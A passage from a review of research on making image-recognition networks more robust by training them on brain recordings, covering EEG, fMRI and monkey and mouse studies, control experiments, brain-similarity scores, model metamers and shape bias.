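- VICReg, which pulls the network's summary of an image toward a summary of the brain's response, while keeping the summaries varied and free of redundancy.

After correction for the number of comparisons, VICReg reliably improved accuracy on four corruptions (low contrast, fog, frost and altered color saturation). Deep canonical correlation analysis improved accuracy on two corruptions (pixelation and JPEG compression) when it matched IT alone, and on none when it matched all three areas. For InfoNCE, the abstract reports two improvements, but the detailed results show only one.

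So whether the same recordings help can depend on the penalty. VICReg's gains also differ from Safarani and colleagues' results, in which V1 data helped with noise and blur but not with weather. V4 and IT data may add something that V1 data lacks, but the two studies also used different networks, penalties and recordings. Jain and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks. Their networks classified only about 45% of clean images correctly, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to a strong classifier.

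### Human EEG

Recording from single neurons requires surgery, so data from people usually come from outside the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which track brain activity by the millisecond but mix signals from large areas. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024), Guo, Choksi and colleagues used EEG recordings from ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs of everyday objects. They trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet both to name the objects and to predict the signals from 17 electrodes at the back of the head.

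They tried 24 ways of connecting the EEG predictor to the classifier. Training each design on each person's data with three random seeds gave 720 networks. They attacked these networks with two forms of PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

All 24 designs were slightly more robust on average than a ResNet-50 trained only to classify. The mean gain was 2.3 percentage points under PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, and 4.2 points under each of two other attacks, PGD with a limit on the overall length of the change and Carlini–Wagner. The best design combined information from the last two of the network's four main blocks and gained 4.4, 8.0 and 7.6 points, respectively.

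The attacks were iterative but could change the images only very slightly. Guo and colleagues describe a change with an overall length of 1 as high strength, but on images of this size that equals changing every value by about 0.66/255, if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Seven of the ten per-pixel limits used to calculate the average gain were also smaller than one brightness step (1/255). The study does not compare the networks with adversarially trained ones.

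Its main finding is that designs that predicted the EEG better also became more robust. The text gives correlations of 0.53 to 0.61, but a figure caption labels the same numbers *R*², the square of the correlation. The caption appears to be right, which would make the relationship stronger than the text implies. For PGD with a limit on the perturbation's overall length, the correlation calculated from the published averages for the 24 designs is 0.78, which squares to 0.61.

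The correlation between EEG prediction and robustness doesn't show that better prediction causes robustness. The published averages compare 24 designs, and a design that feeds the predictor from more useful layers could improve prediction and robustness separately. The researchers also chose the time window, 90 to 140 milliseconds after the image appeared, because it gave the highest correlation, so the reported correlation is somewhat inflated. Shuffled and random signals also made the networks more robust, though the real EEG helped most.

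The networks best predicted signals from electrodes over the earliest visual areas, but gains in robustness correlated more strongly with how well they predicted signals from electrodes slightly farther forward, which pick up more activity from later stages of visual processing. This fits the idea that later visual areas are more useful as a training target, although EEG cannot locate signals precisely.

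### Human fMRI and the search for a mechanism

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is much slower than EEG but can distinguish one visual area from another. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied networks that earlier researchers had trained to match fMRI from seven areas along the human visual pathway. Networks matched to later areas withstood adversarial attacks better than those matched to V1, and all the matched networks withstood them better than networks trained on shuffled or random signals. Dapello and colleagues' results with monkey IT are consistent with this.

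Shao and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that brain data steer a network away from fine detail, which attackers exploit, and toward the coarser patterns that people use. They attacked each network and measured how the perturbations were spread across spatial frequencies, from broad light and dark regions to fine texture. An attack should concentrate on the frequencies that affect a network most.

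They focused on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people need to recognize objects. The more a network relied on this band, the more robust it was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For the coarsest patterns, below 3.5 cycles per image, the correlation was 0.87.

Next they trained new networks to favor particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the structure at all other frequencies. Networks pushed toward the middle band were less robust, and a stronger push reduced their robustness further. Networks pushed toward coarse patterns were at best slightly more robust, even though their reliance on those patterns changed far more than it had in the brain-trained networks.

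The nearly perfect correlation was therefore poor evidence of the cause. It apparently came from only ten networks, seven matched to brain areas and three controls, and any property that changes steadily from V1 to later areas would correlate with robustness in such a set. The correlation between EEG prediction and robustness may also not be causal. Scrambling images is an artificial way to change what a network relies on, so the experiment does not rule out every role for spatial frequency. But it agrees with Safarani and colleagues' finding that filtering out fine detail does not explain what their network learned from V1.

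### How large the gains are

The table lists the main robustness results that have comparable measurements. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Study | Recordings | Test | Result with brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1 | Strongest random noise | Accuracy about 50%, up from about 20% |
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1 | PGD, median change per pixel needed to fool the network | 0.87/255, up from 0.64/255 |
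| Safarani and colleagues | Monkey V1 | 14 distortions | 18% higher accuracy in relative terms |
| Pirlot and colleagues | Monkey V1 | FGSM | Higher accuracy under weak and moderate attacks only |
| Jain and colleagues | Monkey V1, V4 and IT | 19 corruptions | Reliable gains on 4 with the best penalty |
| Guo and colleagues | Human EEG | PGD with a per-pixel limit | 2.3 points higher accuracy on average |

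The gains on noise and other distortions are large enough to matter, at least in small networks. The gains under adversarial attack are much smaller. The mouse study gives the clearest measure of them because Li and colleagues compared their result with adversarial training. They report a median change of 0.029 (7.4/255) for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which is 0.0265 higher than for the ordinary network. Neural regularization with the mouse data raised the ordinary network's figure by 0.0009, or only about 3% of that gap.

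Li and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network can do worse on kinds of change it was not trained to resist, while the mouse data helped with random noise and several kinds of attack. They also say neural regularization is much faster than adversarial training, since it only roughly doubles the training time.

They also suggest combining training on brain data with adversarial training. That experiment would show whether brain data add anything beyond adversarial training, particularly with recordings from IT. It would need to use attacks at the usual limit of 8/255, where the gains measured so far with mouse V1 and human EEG would help little on their own.

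## Control experiments on what the recordings contribute

Networks trained on brain recordings become slightly more robust, but the recordings' content may not be the reason. Any added training penalty changes what a network learns, and some improve robustness regardless of their target. Researchers have therefore replaced the recordings with scrambled data, simple measurements of the images, and the activity of an artificial network to see how much of the gain remains.

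### Scrambled recordings

In the mouse study, Li and colleagues trained two control networks with the same similarity penalty. One used shuffled mouse similarities, and the other used similarities from the artificial network VGG-19, taken from the layer that earlier work had found to resemble V1 most closely. The table gives the median change needed to fool each network.

| Target of the penalty | Change per pixel | Overall length |
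|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.64/255 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 layer | 0.71/255 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.77/255 | 0.11 |
| Mouse data | 0.87/255 | 0.13 |

The shuffled data gave roughly half the gain of the real data, and the V1-like artificial layer did no better than the shuffled data.

One likely reason is that shuffled targets contain no information about any particular pair of images. Unless the network memorizes the pairs, it does best by giving them all the average similarity, which is close to zero because the formula subtracts the mean response. The penalty then reduces the overlap between the network's responses to different images. This could make a network somewhat more robust without any information from a brain.

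In the human EEG study, shuffled and random signals also gave some robustness, though less than real EEG. Guo and colleagues showed this comparison for the design that had gained most from real EEG, which may exaggerate real EEG's advantage. Random numbers contain no information about images or brains, so part of the gain must come from training on a second task. Guo and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the signal alone help, but leave open which statistics matter.

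In their control, Pirlot and colleagues assigned the monkeys' V1 responses to the wrong images. This kept each neuron's distribution of firing rates but removed its sensitivity to what the image showed. If networks trained on the real responses do better than those trained on the mismatched ones, the extra gain must come from what the neurons encode about images.

Scrambled data is therefore a fairer baseline for brain data than an ordinary network. The benefit of the mouse recordings is 0.23/255 per pixel when measured against an ordinary network, but about 0.10/255 when measured against scrambled data.

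### Why even the wrong brain data can help

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, studied a simplified case that they could solve mathematically. A learner has to predict a number from an input with *d* dimensions, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance *σ*². The recorded brain activity responds to only *k* of the *d* directions in which the input can vary. The misalignment *m* is the length of the part of the correct weights that lies in directions the brain ignores. With very large amounts of both kinds of data, the brain data are worth

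$$v=\frac{\sigma^2\,(d-k)^2}{d\,m^2}$$

additional labeled examples.

In an example with 1,000 input dimensions, 100 of which affect the brain, the noise variance is 1 and the correct weights have length 1. If the brain ignores everything that matters for the task, *m* is 1 and the recordings help as much as 810 labeled examples. If *m* is 0.1, they help as much as 81,000. Even irrelevant recordings help somewhat because they pull noisy weight estimates toward zero, a standard way to reduce overfitting. Lewis and colleagues note that fitting structured noise may likewise explain some of the gains reported in experiments with real brain data.

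In this model, brain data is useful because it shows which input directions the brain ignores, so a learner can stop fitting noise in them. If test inputs vary only in directions the brain responds to, the benefit of the recordings falls to zero as the datasets grow. For some adversarial inputs, the brain data is harmful. The model is linear and does not classify images, so these results may not carry over to deep networks. But they suggest looking at what V1 leaves out, which includes fine visual detail.

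### Replacing mouse V1 with pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, asked whether the mouse similarities contain much that the images don't. They treated each image as a list of pixel values, subtracted the mean, and calculated the cosine between the lists for each pair of images. These pixel similarities correlated at 0.83 with the V1 similarities used in the mouse study. The V1 similarities had been denoised, so real V1 activity may depend less on simple pixel similarity.

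Using the pixel similarities directly as the training target helped somewhat against random noise and the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large change to the image and shrinks it while the network keeps making an error. It did not help against FGSM examples transferred from another network. Attias and colleagues then simplified the target further with a threshold *T*, usually 0.8:

$$S^{\text{target}}_{ij}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}>T\\ -1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij}<-T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

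A pair with a pixel similarity of 0.9 gets a target of 1, while a pair with 0.5 gets 0. (The targets stop just short of 1 and −1, where the arctanh function in the penalty is infinite.) The network learns to treat nearly identical images as the same and most other pairs as unrelated. An image and a slightly altered copy have a very high pixel similarity, so this rule comes closer than the mouse data to training the network directly for robustness.

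The thresholded version was as robust as the neural version to Gaussian noise, transferred FGSM and the Boundary Attack. Both failed against SimBA, which makes one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the correct class. The pixel method also worked when Attias and colleagues took the image pairs from the classifier's own training set, and 100 images were enough for a noticeable gain.

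Mouse recordings are therefore unnecessary for these particular gains. The shared failure against SimBA also suggests that the two penalties work in much the same way. But Attias and colleagues tested only noise, corruptions and black-box attacks, and they usually stopped the Boundary Attack after 50 steps, compared with 10,000 when they analyzed the perturbations. Nobody has yet shown that the pixel version reproduces the white-box gains of the mouse study. The result is also weak evidence about recordings from IT, where the similarity between two images should depend more on the objects in them than on their pixels.

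### Reliance on coarse patterns

In a follow-up to the mouse study, *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed that brain data make networks rely on low spatial frequencies, or coarse patterns. They tested this with hybrid images, which combine the coarse patterns of one picture with the fine detail of another from a different class. They varied the cutoff between coarse and fine to find where a network was equally likely to choose either class. The lower that cutoff, the less detail the network needs to recognize the coarse picture.

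Training on mouse data lowered this cutoff from 0.53 to 0.37, and training on monkey data lowered it from 0.43 to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is the finest detail an image can contain. The smallest adversarial perturbations that fooled the mouse-trained network contained coarser patterns than those that fooled an ordinary network, while the difference for monkey data was slight. The average change per pixel needed to produce a chosen wrong answer rose from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255 with mouse data, and from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255 with monkey data. These values are higher than those in the original mouse study partly because forcing a chosen wrong answer is harder than causing any error.

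The difference between the species fits known differences in their vision. Li and colleagues combined published measurements of V1 neurons with the size at which each animal saw the images. Mouse V1 neurons responded most strongly to patterns that repeat about 2.7 times across an image, compared with about 16 times for monkey neurons. The monkeys' visual system passes on much more detail, so training a network to copy it does less to make the network ignore detail.

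If the benefit comes from relying on coarse patterns, blurring the images should also help. Li and colleagues put a fixed blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in front of an ordinary network and trained it on CIFAR-10. This blur preserves 64% of the contrast of a pattern that repeats every ten pixels, but 6% for one that repeats every four. An attack that relies on fine texture therefore loses most of its effect. Because the blur is linear, a white-box attacker can still compute the correct gradient.

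The blurred network was more robust than an ordinary one to both attacks and corruptions. Li and colleagues found that networks other researchers had made robust with adversarial training or distorted images also relied more on coarse patterns. On CIFAR-10, most of these networks, except those trained for corruptions, were about as accurate on corrupted images as expected for a blurred network with the same frequency preference. Too much blur lowered accuracy again because it removed useful detail. The pixel-trained networks of Attias and colleagues also relied more on coarse patterns, and they improved most on corruptions that add fine detail, such as random noise.

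This explanation works best for mouse data and small images. On ImageNet, robust networks fit the blur pattern less well, and two adversarially trained networks did worse than an ordinary one on corrupted images despite relying more on coarse patterns. As reported above, removing fine detail did not reproduce what networks learned from monkey V1, and pushing networks toward coarse patterns did little to reproduce the benefits of training on human fMRI. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that monkey V1 encodes other robust features. A direct test would train a network on brain data while holding its frequency preference fixed, and any remaining gain would need another explanation.

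### A power law from mouse cortex

Another possible substitute is a statistical property of brain activity as a whole. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the animals viewed thousands of images. They broke the joint activity into principal components, patterns ordered by how much of the variation in the responses each explains. The variance *λ* of the *n*th component followed a power law:

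$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 1$$

The tenth component thus has about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth.

Their theory links the exponent to robustness. Later components tend to represent finer differences between images, so giving them too much variance makes the response change sharply when the image changes slightly. Suppose that each component varies like a wave as the image moves through a space of *D* dimensions. The number of waves up to a given frequency grows as that frequency to the power *D*, so the *n*th wave has a frequency of about $n^{1/D}$. A wave's average squared slope is proportional to its variance times its squared frequency, which makes the total

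$$\sum_n n^{-\alpha}\,n^{2/D}$$

This sum is finite only if *α* is greater than 1 + 2/*D*. Natural images vary in many ways, so *D* is large and the limit is just above 1. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that mouse V1 keeps as much detail as it can without becoming too sensitive.

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, imposed this spectrum on networks that classify handwritten digits. They penalized each component from the tenth onward when its variance departed from a 1/*n* curve, more heavily when the variance was too high than when it was too low. A network with one hidden layer became much more robust to FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks, although it was not trained on adversarial examples or brain recordings.

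In deeper networks, a power-law spectrum in the last layer isn't always enough to improve robustness. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing the power law on only the last layer did not improve robustness, while imposing it on all three did. When Nassar and colleagues flattened the spectrum of the middle layer, robustness fell, and a 1/*n* spectrum in the last layer did not restore it. In a convolutional network, however, imposing the power law on the last layer alone was enough.

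Nassar and colleagues also compared their method with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the same gradient that an attacker exploits. This penalty gave more robustness under attack than the power law did, and its networks lacked a 1/*n* spectrum, so a network can be robust without this feature of mouse V1. Against random noise, however, the convolutional networks with the power law did better than those with the gradient penalty. All these tests used digits, and all the attacks relied on gradients, so gradient masking may account for some of the measured robustness.

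Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, tested whether making a network more robust brings its eigenspectrum closer to the brain's. They found a power-law exponent close to 1 in recordings from 166 neurons in macaque V1, then measured ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets. The adversarially trained networks had higher exponents, though still well below 1, and fewer of their units preferred fine detail. Adversarial training thus moves a network toward the brain's spectrum without any brain data. The results also suggest that the power law and the reliance on coarse patterns partly reflect the same property, since a spectrum that falls faster gives less weight to fine detail.

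A single exponent may also be too simple to describe the spectrum of mouse V1. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) cites a more recent observation of a "broken" power law, with different exponents for earlier and later components. If so, a penalty based on 1/*n* would match the brain's spectrum only approximately.

### A simulated brain

These controls leave open how well matching brain activity could work with perfect recordings from a system known to be robust. Mineault and colleagues simulated that case with an artificial network in place of the brain. They trained a small "teacher" network adversarially on a lot of data, then trained "student" networks on less. Some students learned only from the teacher's labels. Others also had to match the similarities between inputs in each of the teacher's three convolutional layers, using only unattacked inputs.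 The data came from MNIST-1D, a collection of short artificial signals that researchers can generate in any quantity.

With the smallest training set and an attack of ε = 0.16, the students had the following robust accuracies:

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher gave about three quarters of the gain from adversarial training, even though the student never trained on attacked images and the teacher's activity was recorded only on clean ones. Similarities between clean images can therefore transmit a good deal of robustness, at least when the teacher is robust and the student can observe all of its activity. The mouse recordings closed only about 3% of the corresponding gap, which suggests that incomplete and noisy recordings, or a less robust source, greatly reduce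 the benefit.

Adding matched similarities to adversarial training, as Li and colleagues had suggested for brain data, raised robust accuracy by at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that roughly doubling the compute for adversarial training could also add one point. A laboratory would have to compare the cost of the extra compute with the cost of the recordings.

In a repeat of the matching experiment on CIFAR-10 with noise added to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank as the noise grew and eventually disappeared. This agrees with the mouse study, in which raw recordings did not give the same robustness as denoised ones.

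Mineault and colleagues conclude that there is "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to more robust networks. They remain optimistic mainly because understanding how the brain forms robust representations could inspire new algorithms, even if copying its activity adds little. They also think better predictive models could remove much of the noise. They estimate that modeling 80% of the explainable variation in a neuron's responses to natural images would take 3 hours of recordings from macaque V1, 8 from mouse V1 or 26 from macaque V4.

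Mineault and colleagues also recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images and training networks on those responses. A network would then get direct information about which small changes the brain ignores, rather than having to infer them from ordinary photographs. The recordings from monkey IT described earlier show that such experiments are possible, but the recorded neurons were no steadier than units in adversarially trained networks. They therefore want future studies to compare brain-trained networks with the best existing defenses, rather than with ordinary networks, as most studies have done.

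## Comparisons across many models: brain similarity and robustness

Researchers can also look for a link between brain similarity and robustness by comparing dozens or hundreds of existing networks. They score how closely each network resembles a brain, measure its robustness, and check whether more brain-like networks are also more robust. These comparisons cover far more designs than a training experiment can, but the networks differ in many ways at once, so a correlation can have several causes.

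### How a brain-similarity score works

The usual score measures how well a network's activity predicts the responses of real neurons. Brain-Score, a public benchmark with a leaderboard, applies it to recordings from several visual areas of macaques. For each neuron *n*, a linear regression predicts the response *y* to an image *x* from the activity *z* of one network layer. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to images left out of the fit, divided by a noise ceiling *c*:

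$$\hat y_n(x)=w_n\cdot z(x)+b_n,\qquad \text{score}_n=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(y_n,\hat y_n)}{c_n}$$

The ceiling is the highest possible correlation given how much the neuron's response varies across repeated presentations of the same image. With a ceiling of 0.8, a correlation of 0.6 gives a score of 0.75. Brain-Score reports the result for the layer that best matches each brain area.

A network can score high and still have features that make it fragile. Suppose a layer has 2,000 units, 100 of which respond to fine textures that V1 neurons ignore. The regression can give those 100 units a weight of zero, so they don't lower the score. Later layers can still use them to classify the image, and an attacker can exploit them.

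Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* that a network may predict brain responses well using only a small part of its activity. They predicted fMRI responses in areas V1 to V4 from eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. About two directions in a layer's activity were typically enough to predict the responses almost as well as the whole layer did. Training raised VGG-16's correlation with the brain responses only from 0.258, with random weights, to 0.285.

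They therefore proposed a more detailed measure, the recovery profile. It starts from the patterns of brain activity that recur when a person sees the same image again. For each such pattern *u*, it gives the share that a network's predictions can reproduce:

$$\text{coverage}(u)=\lVert Q^{\top}u\rVert^2$$

The columns of *Q* are perpendicular patterns of length 1 that span the network's predictions, and *u* also has length 1. Coverage is 1 if the predictions can reproduce all of the pattern *u* and 0 if they can reproduce none of it. Nakamura and colleagues compared 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks that predicted brain responses almost equally well. In 23 of the pairs, average coverage differed by more than it did for 90% of similarly matched pairs of human brains.

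Scoring a network by its best-matching layer can also mislead. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight networks with human EEG, layer by layer. In convolutional networks, the deep layers matched the EEG much less well than the early layers did, even in CORnet-S, whose last stage represents IT. Transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part at each layer, matched the EEG well throughout. A convolutional network can therefore get a high score from an early layer even though its output is computed in later layers that resemble the brain much less.

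### Robust networks predict early visual areas better

A comparison of 30 ImageNet networks led to VOneNet. Dapello and colleagues measured how well each network predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images of textures and noise, and how accurately it classified images under very weak PGD attacks. The correlation between the two measures was 0.85. It rose to 0.94 when they divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy, so the correlation was not simply due to some networks being better classifiers overall.

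Three of the 30 networks were adversarially trained, and they had the highest V1 scores and the highest accuracy under attack. Without them the correlation was still 0.73. However, the researchers had chosen attacks weak enough to reveal differences among ordinary networks. When they made the attacks four times stronger, the correlation across all 30 networks was 0.82. The ordinary networks then differed much less, so the three adversarially trained networks probably account for most of that correlation. At the attack strengths used on standard benchmarks, ordinary networks all score close to zero, which leaves almost no differences for similarity to V1 to predict.

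Kong and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.77, across 40 networks and a different set of V1 recordings. They also compared versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 trained with and without adversarial training. For both designs, the adversarially trained version predicted V1 responses better across a wide range of training perturbation sizes. Because the design stayed the same within each comparison, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across unrelated networks. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that adversarial training improved predictions in V4 as well as V1.

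The recovery profiles agree with this for human brains. Nakamura and colleagues divided each network's average coverage by the typical coverage achieved when they predicted one person's responses from another's, so a score of 1 means that a network does as well as another human brain. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.902. Versions trained in other ways scored 0.864 (ordinary labels), 0.852 (no labels) and 0.838 (image captions). But SigLIP, a larger network trained on images and text without adversarial examples, scored 0.929, so adversarial training is not the only way to get a high score. The differences among the ResNets are also small and only suggestive, because there was just one network per training method.

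### More accurate networks can be worse models of IT

For years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted IT better. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that the best available predictions of IT had started to get worse as networks became more accurate on ImageNet. They tested 135 networks on recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. The monkeys fixated on different points in each photograph, which produced a map of the parts that made the neurons fire.

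The set's 15 networks trained to resist noise or adversarial examples faced the same trade-off. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and the surroundings associated with faces, while the best-fitting units of an adversarially trained ResNet often responded to the background. The study used only 14 photographs per monkey, but its sequel found a similar turning point in Brain-Score's IT data. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), the best IT scores rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then fell.

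Robust networks are more human-like by another measure. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of an image that helped them recognize the object. Researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best, and its maps explained about half the variance in the human ones. This is not very surprising, because the network maps come from the gradient of the decision with respect to the pixels. Attackers follow much the same gradient, and adversarial training changes it directly.

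Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks to make these maps resemble the human ones. These six predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. The parts of an image a network relies on therefore seem to matter more for matching IT than how well it resists attacks.

### Images that only a network finds identical

Adversarial examples show that a network can be too sensitive, because it reacts to a change that people ignore. A network can also be too insensitive, and treat images as identical although people see completely different things in them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such images. They started from random noise *x′* and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity *f* at a chosen stage of the network as a real photograph *x*:

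$$\min_{x'}\ \frac{\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

The result is a model metamer. Every later stage of the network also responds the same way to the metamer and the photograph, so the network assigns both to the same class. If the network discarded only the information that people discard, people would recognize the object in the metamer too.

People choosing among 16 classes did little better than guessing on metamers made from the last stages of ordinary networks. Many of these metamers looked like noise. The first five networks tested included those ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score at the time. Across 26 networks, Brain-Score results did not significantly predict how recognizable the metamers were for any of the four brain areas examined. Metamers made from networks trained to recognize speech were also hard for people to recognize.

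Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognizable, though never as recognizable as photographs. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But greater robustness did not by itself make metamers more recognizable. Robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.73 across the 26 networks, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

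A comparison of two versions of AlexNet supports the same conclusion. One had VOneNet's front end, and the other smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution. They were equally robust to adversarial attacks, but the smoothed version had much more recognizable metamers. Accuracy on corrupted or otherwise unusual images didn't predict how recognizable metamers were either.

Other networks also failed to recognize most late-stage metamers from ordinary networks, so much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network. People may have undetected peculiarities of this kind too. But adversarial training and smoothing considerably reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a system can recognize objects with fewer of them.

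### A U-shaped relation with human judgments

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared networks with people's judgments instead of neural recordings. They scored 491 networks against more than 425,000 similarity ratings that about 1,200 people had given to pairs of images. They predicted that networks with either high or low similarity to people would learn new classes from few examples better than networks in between.

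The prediction comes from information theory. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a cat than a truck?" The student's own sense of similarity disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction *ε* of these questions. Each answer then carries

$$C=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With no disagreement, an answer carries one full bit. At 10% disagreement it carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs about twice as many answers, and at 40% it carries 0.03 bits, so the student needs about 34 times as many. At 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them.

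The networks did show a U-shape in few-shot learning. The table, which uses the similarity measure that best predicted performance, gives their accuracy on three sets of images unlike ordinary ImageNet photographs. Each column averages five networks.

| Test images | Most similar to people | Closest to average | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
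| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These groups may also differ in general ability. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for ImageNet accuracy, a network's distance from average similarity (squared, to capture the U-shape) correlated with accuracy on these images at only about 0.15 to 0.24, explaining at most 6% of the variance. The U-shape was clearer for renditions and sketches than for the misleading photographs. They did not test gradient-based attacks.

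The theory may not explain the low-alignment end of the U. It requires networks that disagree with people more than half the time and correct for this by reversing their answers, which would be strange for networks trained on human labels. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that all the networks in one family, BEiT, were very unlike people but good at few-shot learning. A few such families could produce a U-shape without any reversed answers. Either way, a network can handle unfamiliar images fairly well without organizing them as people do, and making an unusual network slightly more human-like may not help it.

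### What happens as networks grow

If brain similarity kept rising with scale, larger networks might acquire whatever benefits it brings without any help from neuroscience. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, tested more than 600 networks on eight datasets of monkey and human recordings. Brain similarity *S* followed a curve that flattens out:

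$$S=E-A\,(X+10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

*X* is the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the amount of compute, *E* is the level at which similarity stops improving, and the other letters are fitted constants. Adding data improved similarity more than adding parameters did, as Gokce and Schrimpf's smaller 2025 study had suggested.

Brain-inspired architecture mattered mainly when data were scarce. CORnet-S was much more brain-like than transformers after little training, but with enough data the transformers caught up and could overtake it. More accurate networks also had higher average similarity, with diminishing returns but without the downturn that Linsley and colleagues reported. The results possibly differ because Gokce and colleagues averaged over many brain areas and varied training systematically, while Linsley and colleagues followed the best IT scores among networks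 built in very different ways. Neither study gives reason to expect that further scaling alone will make networks much more brain-like.

Fine-tuning on brain recordings raised similarity beyond the plateau, but only slightly. For one small transformer, average similarity rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while classification accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Such small gains in similarity may help explain why training on recordings has improved robustness only modestly. The number of images used to fit the regression affected the scores more than pretraining or fine-tuning did, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

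### What the correlations say about causes

The best-supported causal claim is that adversarial training makes networks more similar to early visual areas, because Kong and colleagues changed the training and kept the architecture the same. The claim doesn't extend to IT, which robust networks matched no better than other networks did. The metamer results also suggest that the increased similarity may depend on something specific to adversarial training rather than on robustness.

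Similarity and robustness can also rise together because of a third factor. Suppose a V1 neuron responds only to a coarse pattern *c*, while a network unit responds to *c* + *b f*, where *f* is fine detail. If *c* and *f* vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between neuron and unit is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

Lowering *b* from 1 to 0.5 raises this correlation from 0.71 to 0.89 and halves how much an attacker can change the unit's response by altering fine detail. This makes the unit more brain-like and more robust, but neither change causes the other.

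Figures from Kong and colleagues allow a rough test of this explanation. The team scored how closely each network's preferences for coarse and fine patterns matched those of V1. This score correlated at 0.54 with robustness and at 0.66 with how well the network predicted V1. Robustness and V1 prediction correlated at 0.77 with each other. If the score fully explained that link, the correlation should vanish among networks with the same score. The standard formula for a partial correlation gives 0.65, so most of the link remains. However, the score records only each unit's preferred spatial frequency, and a better measure of smoothness might explain more. The 1/*n* spectrum that Nassar and colleagues imposed on their networks explains less. Its exponent correlated at only 0.36 with robustness, and this result depended on the type of regression used to choose the layer.

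Training dataset size is another possible common cause of brain similarity and robustness. Larger datasets raise brain similarity until it levels off, and Feather and colleagues cite evidence that larger datasets also improve accuracy on unusual images. In a comparison that mixes networks trained on small and large datasets, the more brain-like networks could therefore be more accurate on sketches even if their similarity to the brain contributes nothing to that accuracy.

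The claim that brain similarity itself causes robustness has the least support from these comparisons. VOneNet's front end explains 37.5% of the variance in V1 responses, about as much as adversarially trained networks do, but it adds little robustness without its noise, so matching V1 is not enough to make a network robust. For IT, training CORnet-S on macaque recordings made it more robust. This is better evidence for the claim than any of the correlations, but it doesn't show which property of the recordings helped.

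## Shape bias and human-like errors

A network can also resemble people in its behavior, regardless of its internal activity. Researchers mostly measure this by shape bias, which is whether a network classifies objects by shape or by surface texture, and error consistency, which is whether it fails on the same images as people. Networks have become much more human-like on both measures since 2018, largely without brain-inspired components.

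### A cat with an elephant's skin

The standard test picture has the shape of a cat and the wrinkled gray skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such cue-conflict images in 16 classes, using software that repaints one picture with the texture of another. They ignored answers that matched neither cue and calculated

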